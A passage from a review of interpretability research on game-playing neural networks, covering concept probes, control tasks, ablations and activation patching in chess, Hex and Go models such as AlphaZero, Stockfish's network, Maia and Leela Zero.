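The rules of chess also link some concepts in ways that no choice of positions can separate. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen. Suppose a white rook on e1 pins Black's queen on e7 to the king on e8. To test whether the network represents "White can capture the queen", a researcher would want a second position in which this is false and everything else is the same.

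No edit can remove the rook's attack on the queen without changing something else about the position. Moving the queen off the file exposes the king to the rook. Putting a black pawn on e5 blocks the attack but changes the material and the pawn structure, and removing the rook changes the material even more. A researcher can at best use several kinds of edit, so that they don't all share the same side effect, and check whether the probe's output changes in the same way for each.

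Matched pairs are still useful if the researcher chooses what to hold constant. Press and Golubev asked language models for properties that separate the positions after a good move from those after a worse one. To catch properties that fit by accident, they added "nearby negatives", which share the first moves of a good line but follow a later mistake that loses the advantage. A property such as "Black has a pawn on d6" is often still true after the mistake, so it fails the test. These pairs keep the board similar but change the value. To separate a concept from value, a researcher would instead need positions of equal value that differ in the concept.

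### What probe controls can detect

McGrath and colleagues' three controls (the raw input, an untrained network and random labels) cannot detect the value confound. A layer that encodes only value would pass all three, because value is hard to read from the raw input or an untrained network and is unrelated to random labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding control for language models. Someone who probes for parts of speech may find that the probe has simply memorised that "walk" is a verb. Hewitt and Liang therefore give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train a second probe on these labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

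selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe powerful enough to memorise arbitrary labels does well on both the real and the random labels, so its selectivity is low. A confounder can make selectivity high even when the representation doesn't encode the property, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that it does. In the illustration, the value-only layer would score 0.64 on king safety and about 0 on random labels, so its selectivity would be almost 0.64.

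Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74% on a control task with random labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, although in other tests it was the most selective of the methods compared. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when labels are random.

A better control for chess would let the control probe use value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state will succeed, and patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning. For the control, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same point in the chain. The control probe can still learn that early states do better, so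 any advantage of the real probe must come from something else. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls.

One control for chess would be to shuffle the king-safety scores among positions within the same narrow band of value. *Excess Separability* (2026) combines random labels with the strongest classifier built from the nuisance difference alone. In chess, a probe would have to predict king safety better than the best predictor that uses only value and piece counts. Either control deals with the value confound, but neither shows whether the network uses what the probe has found.

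### Probes and forced wins in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used both probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, and White the left and right. Pieces never move, and there are no draws.

Hex players learn templates, which are patterns with known consequences. In a bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent takes one cell, the player connects the pieces by taking the other. Lovering and colleagues chose nine such concepts. Seven concern connections, including bridges, edge templates and two kinds of ladder. The other two are dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them, and captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already.

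For each concept, the Hex study generated 2,500 boards on a 9-by-9 grid. It placed the concept's template on the board, added random enemy pieces, and made negative examples by scattering the template's pieces. This keeps the number of pieces the same with and without the concept, whereas in ordinary game positions it would differ. As a control, the study rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards hold the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. Selectivity is the drop in the probe's accuracy from the original boards to the scrambled ones.

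The probes were selective for most concepts, especially in what Lovering and colleagues call the short-term version, where extra pieces connect the template to the edges so that using it wins the game. Short-term concepts were easiest to detect in the final layers and long-term ones in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts need information from the whole board or feed directly into the choice of move.

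Another possible explanation is the value confound, in which the probes detect who is winning rather than the template. On the short-term boards, having the template largely coincides with having a won game, and the final layers are closest to the value output. The scrambled control cannot rule this out, because scrambling destroys both the template and the information about who is winning. Dead cells provide a small check. By definition they don't affect the result, so knowing who is winning should give a probe little help in identifying them. The probes did do worse on dead and captured cells, but this could also be because the network has little reason to learn about cells that don't matter.

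The tests of play require more than a correct evaluation. On each of 100 boards per concept, the opponent attacks the template and the program must find the right reply or lose. In a bridge, for example, the program must take the second cell after the opponent takes the first. The researchers made any other reply lose because AlphaZero gets no reward for winning quickly and often plays a slower winning move.

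By the end of training, the program passed these tests for all seven connection concepts, but it still filled dead or captured cells in about a quarter of the tests for such cells. With search, it began to pass earlier in training than the policy network did alone, and its play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds the concepts first and the network then learns them.

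When the full program passes a test, that is weak evidence about the concepts in its network, because search can find the only move that doesn't lose. A pass by the policy network alone is better evidence, but the researchers note that every test for a connection could also be described as a test of stopping a chain that is about to win. They also didn't check whether the probe and the program failed on the same boards. The probe results and the test results agree on average, but without that check they may concern different representations.

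### King safety in Stockfish's network

Stockfish now uses a small neural network that evaluates positions but does not propose moves. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared this network with Stockfish's older hand-written evaluation. They used version 14.1, which contained both, and 100,000 positions from a Leela data set.

They first tried to reproduce each evaluation as a weighted sum of Stockfish's terms. They then calculated each term's Shapley value, the average amount it adds to r² across all possible orders of adding the terms.

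| Term | Hand-written evaluation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (how hard an endgame is to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Pálsson and Björnsson write that the terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. This conflicts with their Shapley values for the network, which add up to about 0.75 and should sum to the full r².

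The table also roughly shows how much the value confound matters for each concept. Each figure would equal ρ² if the terms were uncorrelated. Because they are correlated, the figures are only a guide, but they suggest that value alone could reproduce much of the material score and little of the king safety or threats scores. The illustrative correlation of 0.8 is realistic for material but probably too high for Stockfish's version of king safety.

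Pálsson and Björnsson then probed the input and the first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input, and the score for "winnable" more than quadrupled. King safety and threats scored poorly in both places.

The network can evaluate attacks well despite these low scores. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the network and the hand-written function disagreed about which side was clearly better. The network was usually more accurate about forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The hand-written function often overestimated the danger from a rook or queen that could immediately attack the king. They conclude that the network has learned a different and more effective way to evaluate king safety.

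McGrath and colleagues linked AlphaZero's representation of the opponent's next move to the training of its policy. Stockfish's network detects threats but has no policy, so a network can learn to recognise such tactics from evaluation alone.

### Retraining without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson later measured how much a concept contributes to playing strength in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every position that contained a particular concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal network.

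Leaving out positions in which only one side had a queen lowered the network's strength by 31.6 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. The drop was 21.7 points for positions in which only one side had two bishops and 10.0 for those in which only one side had two knights. Leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a contrived concept, made no reliable difference.

Linear probes' accuracy on the normal network correlated with these losses at 0.69. But the probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64. Subtracting the accuracy on the network retrained without the concept raised it to 0.83, or to 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six concepts.

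Retraining a network without positions that contain a concept tests whether experience of that concept improves play, which probe accuracy does not measure. However, leaving out those positions also removes examples of other concepts that tend to occur in them, and few researchers can retrain a large network for every concept they want to study.

### Removing or changing a direction

It is cheaper to remove a concept from the activations of a finished network. If w is the list of a probe's weights, one can delete everything that lies along it:

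z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w.

In a layer that holds only value, the king-safety probe points in the direction of value. Deleting that direction would make the original probe give the same answer for every position, but it would also damage the network's evaluation of every kind of position. If the network then played worse, the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been using king safety.

Pálsson and Björnsson describe two further difficulties from earlier research. Linear removal can leave traces from which later layers recover the concept, and if a probe relies on other features, the researcher may remove those instead. A fairer test would remove value first, then the rest of the king-safety direction, and compare the damage with the effect of removing a random direction of similar size.

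McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the activations from which they can read a concept and watching which other concepts change in later layers. This avoids the pinned-queen problem because the pieces stay where they are. It also tests directly whether the network uses the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. However, the changed activations may be unlike any that a real position produces, and the later layers could then respond incoherently.

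The value confound affects this experiment too. If pushing along a supposed king-safety direction lowers the network's evaluation, the direction may just represent value. An effect specific to kings would be better evidence, such as a higher probability for moves that defend the king and little change in positions where neither king is in danger.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this kind of test. It studies Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, and changes only the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. The positions were chosen so that the network blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Linear probes recovered 172 concepts, from control of particular squares to king safety, with an average accuracy of about 96% that hardly changed with the rating.

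The board is the same at every rating, and so is its objective value, so differences in value cannot explain the change in play. The probes could still rely on value equally at every rating, but value is unlikely to account for 96% accuracy on so many different facts.

Jiao and colleagues then amplified internal features associated with each concept. At the lowest ratings, the network chose the best move in 42.7% of positions, up from 14.4%, while amplifying random features gave only 16.3%. This comparison shows that the gain didn't come from simply disturbing the network, but the amplified features could still be tracking who is winning rather than the concept.

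Another of their experiments tests that possibility better. They retrained only the network's output layer, separately for each concept, and raised best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings to 82.8%. Much of the improvement disappeared when they applied these layers to positions involving other concepts. If each layer had merely learned to make better use of a general estimate of who is winning, the improvement should have carried over.

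## Unfamiliar openings and player skill in chess transformers

Unlike AlphaZero, many chess transformers have learned from human games or from Stockfish's choices. Researchers have used them to test two further ideas about expertise: that a player who understands a concept can recognise it in an unfamiliar position, and that strong players process a position differently from weak ones.

### Concepts on a shuffled back rank

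Strong players memorise long opening sequences, and a network can too. Chess960, also called Fischer Random, makes this knowledge useless by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns. The king must start between the rooks, the bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, and Black's pieces mirror White's, which leaves 960 starting positions. The pieces move as usual and the aim is still checkmate, so controlling the centre remains useful.

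Human experts should cope fairly well with unfamiliar openings. In Chase and Simon's experiment, the master's memory advantage disappeared on random boards, but Chess960 games still produce familiar patterns such as pawn chains and castled kings. According to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), people can find legal moves and calculate short tactics even on random boards, although familiar patterns no longer help them.

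In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Semyon Lomasov and colleagues looked for the same robustness in a transformer with 270 million parameters. Anian Ruoss and colleagues had trained it on Stockfish's evaluations of positions from online games. The transformer reaches a rating of 2750 in standard chess without search, but its Chess960 play is closer to an amateur's.

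The study covers six concepts: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, knight outposts (knights on advanced, well-protected squares), open files and diagonals, and pawn advances on either side of the board. The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts selected to illustrate strategic ideas. For Chess960, the researchers built a set of 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept, and had players rated above 2200 label them.

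The network reads a position as a line of text with a move added at the end. It splits the text into 79 tokens and computes 1,024 activations for each token in each of 18 layers. Lomasov and colleagues searched layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 with three methods. Logistic regression is the kind of linear probe that McGrath and colleagues used for yes-or-no concepts. A small neural network read all 79 tokens together. A concept vector compares pairs of positions, using weights v that minimise

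λ Σ|v_i| + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺),

where r⁺ holds the activations for a position with the concept and r⁻ those for a position without it. A pair adds to this total only if the position without the concept gets the higher score, and λ again controls how sparse the weights are.

Concept vectors were the most accurate of the three methods:

| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Fitted and tested on Chess960 |
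|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. They report a drop of 10–20% in their abstract, but their detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three methods, with only four of 18 comparisons exceeding ten points. If guessing scores 50%, the concept vectors kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing.

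The accuracy of concept vectors also fell with depth, from about 80–85% for well-defined concepts in layers 2 and 5 to typically 50–65% by layer 15. In AlphaZero, by contrast, many concepts became easier to read up to about layer 10. Lomasov and colleagues think the deeper layers shift towards "alien" representations that help win games but no longer match human ideas.

There may be a simpler explanation. Two of the three methods read only the activations at the token for the network's chosen move, and some of the concepts are themselves kinds of move. A probe could detect "advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns" just because the chosen move advances one of those pawns. This would be easiest in the early layers, where the token still mostly encodes the move itself, and harder in later layers, where it has to encode how good the move is. A probe given only the board and the chosen move would show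 how much of the early accuracy comes from this shortcut, but the study includes no such baseline.

### Missing concepts or poor transfer

Fitting new probes on Chess960 did not recover the lost accuracy. Concept vectors fitted on Chess960 averaged 72.0%, compared with 73.9% for those fitted on standard chess, and the figures for logistic regression were 65.3% and 69.3%. The new probes should have recovered the loss if the network still represented a concept such as knight outposts in Chess960, but in a slightly different direction of its activations than after standard openings. A probe fitted on standard chess would then partly miss the concept.

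This seems to favour the explanation that the concepts are missing, but the new probes had only 40 examples per concept. The researchers set aside a fifth for testing each time, which left about 32 examples to fit 1,024 weights. A probe fitted on so little data would probably do badly on standard chess too. Fitting probes on equally few standard positions would measure how badly they do.

Lomasov and colleagues also fitted probes on standard and Chess960 positions together, which brought the concept vectors back to an average of 82.8%. But the test positions were mixed too, and probably mostly from standard chess, so a good average could hide poor results on Chess960.

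The labels could also explain the drop in accuracy. Different experts chose the two sets of positions, and if the Chess960 examples illustrate their concepts less clearly, accuracy would fall even for a network that had every concept. To rule this out, the same experts would need to label new positions from standard games.

Chess960 provides separate evidence. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network, with about 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's preferred move. Although nothing restricted the network to legal moves, 99.36% of its moves were legal in Chess960 games, compared with 99.92% in standard chess. Its Lichess rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. Those ratings come from different groups of opponents, but its rank within each group was also similar, above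 42.9% of Chess960 players and 48.5% of standard players.

Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the same network did much worse in Chess960, coming fifth of six compared with third in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results against Stockfish and against humans differ because Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, while human opponents can't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either. Memorised first moves cannot fully explain the network's decline, because Stockfish played the first ten turns of each Chess960 game before the tournament players took over.

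The network still follows the rules but loses some of its strategic skill. This loss makes it plausible that some concepts are weaker in unfamiliar positions, but the probe results alone show only that probes fitted on standard chess transfer imperfectly.

### Estimating a player's skill from the moves

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tests the idea that skill changes how a network processes a game. Adam Karvonen trained small language models only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". He did not give them ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

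Information about where the pieces are helps a model predict legal moves. Karvonen fitted a linear probe for each square to classify it into one of 13 categories, either empty or occupied by one of the six types of piece on either side. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for the same model with random weights. Another probe used activations from between turns 25 and 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 69.3% with random weights. Information about skill helps predict the next character because weak and strong players choose different moves.

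Karvonen then altered both kinds of information. To delete a piece, he subtracted the probe's direction for that piece and square from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the model uses this representation of the board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on that board from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, the illegal moves were mostly moves of the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

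Karvonen computed a skill vector by averaging the model's activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average from 2,000 games by weak players. In normal games against Stockfish, adding this vector to the larger model's activations during play raised its score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the score much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%.

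Karvonen's explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so the model predicts more of it. His skill probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of such games as low-skill. A language model trained on human games may therefore play badly in a strange position even though it could play better. This cannot explain the Chess960 results of Lomasov and colleagues, whose network receives only the current position and learned from Stockfish, but it is a reason for caution in interpreting an imitation-trained network's failures in unfamiliar positions.

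### Setting the skill directly

Later networks take the player's rating as an input, so researchers no longer have to find and alter an estimate of skill. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced nine separate networks, each trained on players of one level, with a single network. Probes of this network recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation more accurately at higher rating settings, but detected the bishop pair and possible queen captures about equally well at every setting. These results suggest that skill changes how the network assesses a position more than how it represents simple facts about it.

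Jiao and colleagues found the same stability across 172 concepts. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the information stays in much the same form. Retraining the output layer on activations from the highest rating alone also worked almost as well, and the network then found the best move in 80.0% of positions at the lowest ratings. Like Karvonen's intervention, these results show that a network can play badly while retaining information that supports better moves. But all 172 concepts describe the current board, so a low rating could still weaken the calculation of future moves.

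Maia-3, the newest network in the series, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. It learned from Lichess blitz games, sampled so that all skill levels counted equally. Like Leela, it has a separate list of activations for each square. A rating k enters as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers,

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

Changing k therefore moves the input along a straight line while all the network's weights stay the same.

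### Deeper layers at higher ratings

David Litman of the Salk Institute used this input to study where Maia-3 chooses a move in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, published in September 2026. He used the 23-million-parameter version, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, he ablated each head in turn and recorded how much a particular move's raw score changed, before the network converted scores to probabilities. If the other moves' scores stay the same, a change of 1 in this score changes the move's log odds by 1.

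Litman summarised the results as a centre of mass,

COM = Σ l·m_l / Σ m_l,

where l is the number of a layer, from 0 to 7, and m_l is the total size of the changes from ablating its heads. A higher value means that the heads with the most influence on the move lie deeper in the network.

The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once. Litman collected 500 for each of four piece types and kept those that were the network's first choice at every rating. As the rating increased from 700 to 2500, the centre of mass moved deeper by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. It moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. When Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times, the shifts were far smaller than the real ones (p < 0.001).

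Roughly half or more of each shift occurred between ratings of 700 and 1100. The effect is largest between beginners and casual players, so it is weaker evidence of how strong amateurs differ from masters.

The shift also occurred for moves that became less likely at higher ratings, so greater confidence in good moves does not by itself explain it. The best alternatives to the forks moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper even as their probability fell, and blunders moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. Litman found a similar shift with a measure that needs no ablation. When he decoded the activations after each layer as if they were the final ones, forks reached 75% of their final score in later layers at higher ratings.

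All kinds of moves therefore shift somewhat, and knight forks shift more. In a larger set of positions, knight forks shifted 0.51 layers further than the best other move on the same board. To find out why, Litman changed the boards so that the knight's move gave check without attacking the queen, or attacked the queen without giving check. These moves shifted by 0.40 and 0.34 layers, compared with 0.86 for the full fork. He notes that the fork's shift exceeds the other two combined, which would fit if the network represents a fork as more than a check plus an attack. But centres of mass are averages and do not simply add, so this comparison is weak evidence.

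The centre moves because the effects of individual heads change with rating. One head in layer 2 had about the same effect on forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. The layer-5 head links squares that are a knight's move apart. At higher ratings, the network still uses the early computation and adds more specialised ones.

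Litman compares this with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they improve, but a deeper layer does not correspond to a later move. If looking further ahead required deeper heads, longer puzzles should show larger shifts, but they did not. Compared with the best other move, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was close to zero for sacrifices, which often have to be calculated, so the shift depended more on the type of move than on the length of the solution.

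The results therefore support the hypothesis that skill changes this network's processing, but not the hypothesis that the change is longer calculation. Litman ablated only attention heads, so the layers' other components could behave differently. He has studied only one network size in detail, although early results for the smaller and larger versions agree.

### A head that suppresses aimless knight moves

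Litman's earlier work on the smallest version of Maia-3, with 5 million parameters, shows how easy it is to misread an attention head. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (July 2026) traced knight forks to head 5 of layer 5. The head looked like a fork detector because ablating it lowered the forks' scores by 2.78 on average, while no other head in the layer changed them by more than 0.14.

However, all these tests used knight moves. A month later, in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman tried forks by pawns, and ablating the head changed their scores by only 0.10. He then tested knight moves that attack a piece without creating a real threat, for example because the piece is defended. Ablating the head raised the scores of these moves by 0.56 when the target was a queen and 0.13 when it was a rook, so the head had been suppressing these empty threats. The scores hardly changed when the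 target was a bishop.

The head also suppressed bad moves that attack nothing. Without it, the scores of these moves rose by 0.78, compared with 0.27 for bad moves that make a threat. Litman now calls it a "knight move auditor" that supports useful knight moves and suppresses aimless ones.

Part of this result follows from how he labelled the moves. A good move was the network's own first choice, and a move counted as bad only if the network gave it a probability of at most 2%. Since the head helps to determine those probabilities, it tends to support moves labelled good and suppress those labelled bad. The labelling does not explain why aimless moves are suppressed about three times as strongly as bad threats, or the results for empty threats. Using labels from Stockfish alone would be a better test.

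Litman sees a resemblance to de Groot's finding that masters differ from weaker players less in how deeply they calculate than in what they see at once. The resemblance is loose, because de Groot did not measure how quickly players reject bad moves, and Litman tested the head only at a high rating. Linking the head to expertise would require showing that it suppresses aimless moves less at lower ratings.

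### What imitation and self-play can each show

Networks trained on human games contain information about people that self-taught networks lack. The first Maia networks, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), predicted human moves better than Stockfish or Leela. Even a network trained on 1900-rated players correctly predicted 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players, which matched the best result of either engine at any level. To predict human moves this well, a network has to learn typical mistakes as well as good moves.

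Networks that predict human moves can also reveal habits that have little to do with the best move. Changing the opponent's rating altered the predictions of Tang and colleagues' model in up to 6% of positions, and changing the player's own rating altered them in up to 22%. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicts moves better when it is also given the seven preceding positions. Those positions seldom affect which move is best, but they can show what a player is planning.

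However, these networks learn which moves people play, not how people find them. Maia-3 matches human choices 57.1% of the time, but it could do so by a very different process from the one people use. If a network computes more deeply when it predicts the moves of higher-rated players, that suggests a hypothesis about those players, which psychologists would have to test on people.

Self-taught networks are better evidence about chess itself than networks trained on human games. Monroe and colleagues found internal features for forks and pins in Maia-3, but Maia-3 may have these features because human players use forks and pins. That explanation can't apply to AlphaZero, which learned without human games. AlphaZero can also develop ideas that no human game contains. However, it has no setting for human skill, and its early checkpoints are poor stand-ins for human beginners because they have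 different weights and make different mistakes than beginners do.

The network in the Chess960 study belongs to neither group. It learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions taken from human games, so its concepts could come from the engine, from the kinds of position people reach, or from chess itself.

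## Ladders, annotated games and encircled groups in Go networks

Go has a tactic called the ladder that either works or fails, and beginners soon learn to tell which. Researchers can therefore test a more exact hypothesis about ladders than about king safety in chess. Like many chess concepts, king safety is a matter of degree, and two strong players may disagree about whether a king is safe.

### Liberties and ladders

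Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) defines a group as stones that share liberties and leave the board together.

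A group with one liberty is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In a ladder, the attacker puts a small group in atari and the defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, so the group is in atari again and the defender has to extend in the other direction. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge, where it runs out of liberties. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands on the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

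Each diagonal step of a ladder takes four moves, two by each side. A ladder that starts four lines in from one corner and runs to the matching point near the opposite corner covers 12 steps, or about 48 moves. People can predict the result because almost every move is forced and the pattern repeats.

Ladders make a good test because a program can work out whether a ladder succeeds, without relying on an expert's judgement, and because one stone on the far side of the board can reverse the result. If two positions differ only by such a stone, a network that uses only the stones around the ladder's start will give the same answer for both and get one of them wrong.

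In a convolutional network like AlphaZero's, information about a ladder breaker moves at most one point per convolution, or two per layer. A diagonal step counts as one point. A breaker 12 diagonal steps away needs 12 convolutions, or six layers, to affect the first move of the ladder. Crossing the board from corner to corner takes 18 convolutions, or nine layers. A network that played out the 12-step ladder one move per convolution would need about 48 convolutions, or 24 layers. The layer at which the answer appears can therefore rule out some ways of computing it.

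### From supplied answers to learned ones

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program (Silver, 2016), did not have to learn to read ladders. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) explains that many Go programs, from AlphaGo to KataGo, the strongest open-source one, have relied on separate code to work out how a ladder ends.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. According to lecture slides on that paper from Rose-Hulman (2024), it learned openings, capturing races and the life and death of groups, but learned ladders only much later in training. Ladders are among the first things human players learn.

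The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes the delay to AlphaGo Zero trying out new moves semi-randomly, whereas human novices extrapolate the repeating pattern. Another likely factor, which Du mentions, is that players almost never play a ladder out. Once both sides can see the result, one of them plays elsewhere, so long ladders are rare in the training games. The two explanations are compatible, since a learner that cannot extrapolate needs more examples.

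### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Du studied Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that reproduces AlphaGo Zero almost exactly and is separate from the chess engine Leela. The network's input contains only the stones, the recent history and whose turn it is, so it has to work out ladders itself. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a 19-by-19 grid with one activation per board point. Du used the network without search.

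The test set had 50 pairs of boards. In each pair, one board had a ladder breaker and the other did not. Black was always the attacker and moved next. Without a breaker, the average log probability of the move that continues the ladder was −0.925, equivalent to a probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, it was −3.375, or 3.4%. The difference is roughly 2.9 in log odds.

To find out which parts of the network produce this difference, Du ran it on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. She measured the effect as

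(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without),

where p is the probability of continuing the ladder. A result of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network responded as if the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 in the first five layers (0 to 4) produced 79.9% of the full difference, while the next most important channel produced 15.7%. Channel 118 contains only 1,805 activations in those layers, so a tiny part of the computation carries most of the information about the breaker. The patching result also shows that the network uses this information, which a successful probe would not show.

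On Du's example board, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder's next move, and channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards by layer 4. The breaker must be about eight points away, and the ladder would take about 30 moves to get there. Four layers contain only eight convolutions, so the network cannot be playing out the moves one by one. It more likely checks whether the defender has a stone somewhere along the diagonal, much as a human player might by looking across the board.

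When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 looked nearly the same, so the channel does not detect ladders as such. Some other part of the network must detect that a ladder has begun. The network seems to compute separately whether there is a ladder and whether anything would break it, which a player combines in the single thought "this ladder works".

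The network also handles ladders in the four diagonal directions separately. Channel 118 is for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Two other researchers, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H, found similar early indicators for the other directions. Humans see these as the same tactic on a rotated board, but a convolutional network's architecture doesn't make it treat rotated positions alike.

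Much of the process remains unexplained. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help to form the signal in channel 118, but together they reproduced only about 40% of its effect. She did not try to trace the information beyond the first five layers because it spreads through so much of the network. The test boards were simple, whereas real ladders can depend on several stones at once. They used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less well. A rough check for a stone on the diagonal would pass Du's test but fail in many harder positions.

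Du made another discovery by examining the network's weights, without drawing on ideas from Go. The network stores information about passing (a player may decline to place a stone) along the top edge of the board. Its weights also give the third row from the bottom some influence on passing. Du predicted that passing would be more likely in a position with its best moves in that row than in the same position rotated, and it was two to three times as likely. A Go player would have had no reason to predict this, because rotating the board makes no difference to the game.

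Other networks read ladders less reliably. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, collected about 1.7 million ladders from games between strong human players, half of them successful escapes. They trained an extra output on two frozen networks to predict whether the defender escapes. Its accuracy was 59.2% on a convolutional network with ten layers and 80.0% on one with seven convolutional and three transformer layers. On a scale from −1 to 1, they counted any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong, so an uncertain predictor could score below 50%.

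Ten layers of two convolutions each are enough to carry information across the whole board, so distance alone does not explain the lower score. The convolutional network receives the information about the ladder breaker but apparently does not use it to answer reliably. Both networks learned from human games, in which most ladders stop early, and both are much smaller than Leela Zero's network.

### Concepts from reviewers' comments

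Researchers can write a program that recognises ladders, but many Go terms are too vague for that. Sente, for example, roughly means having the initiative, and good shape means an efficient arrangement of stones. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore took their labels from players' written comments on games.

Tomlin and colleagues used the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed games by weaker players. Its 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each comment, they recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms it contained, and which of 60 control words with no special meaning in Go. They also wrote rules to detect ladders, eyes, walls (lines of adjacent stones) and cuts (moves that separate two groups) on the board.

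They then fitted linear probes on every layer of two policy networks. One used a design from *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), had learned to imitate 228,000 games, and played like a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger program that learned by self-play. The probes were trained to predict from the activations whether the comment on a position contained a given word.

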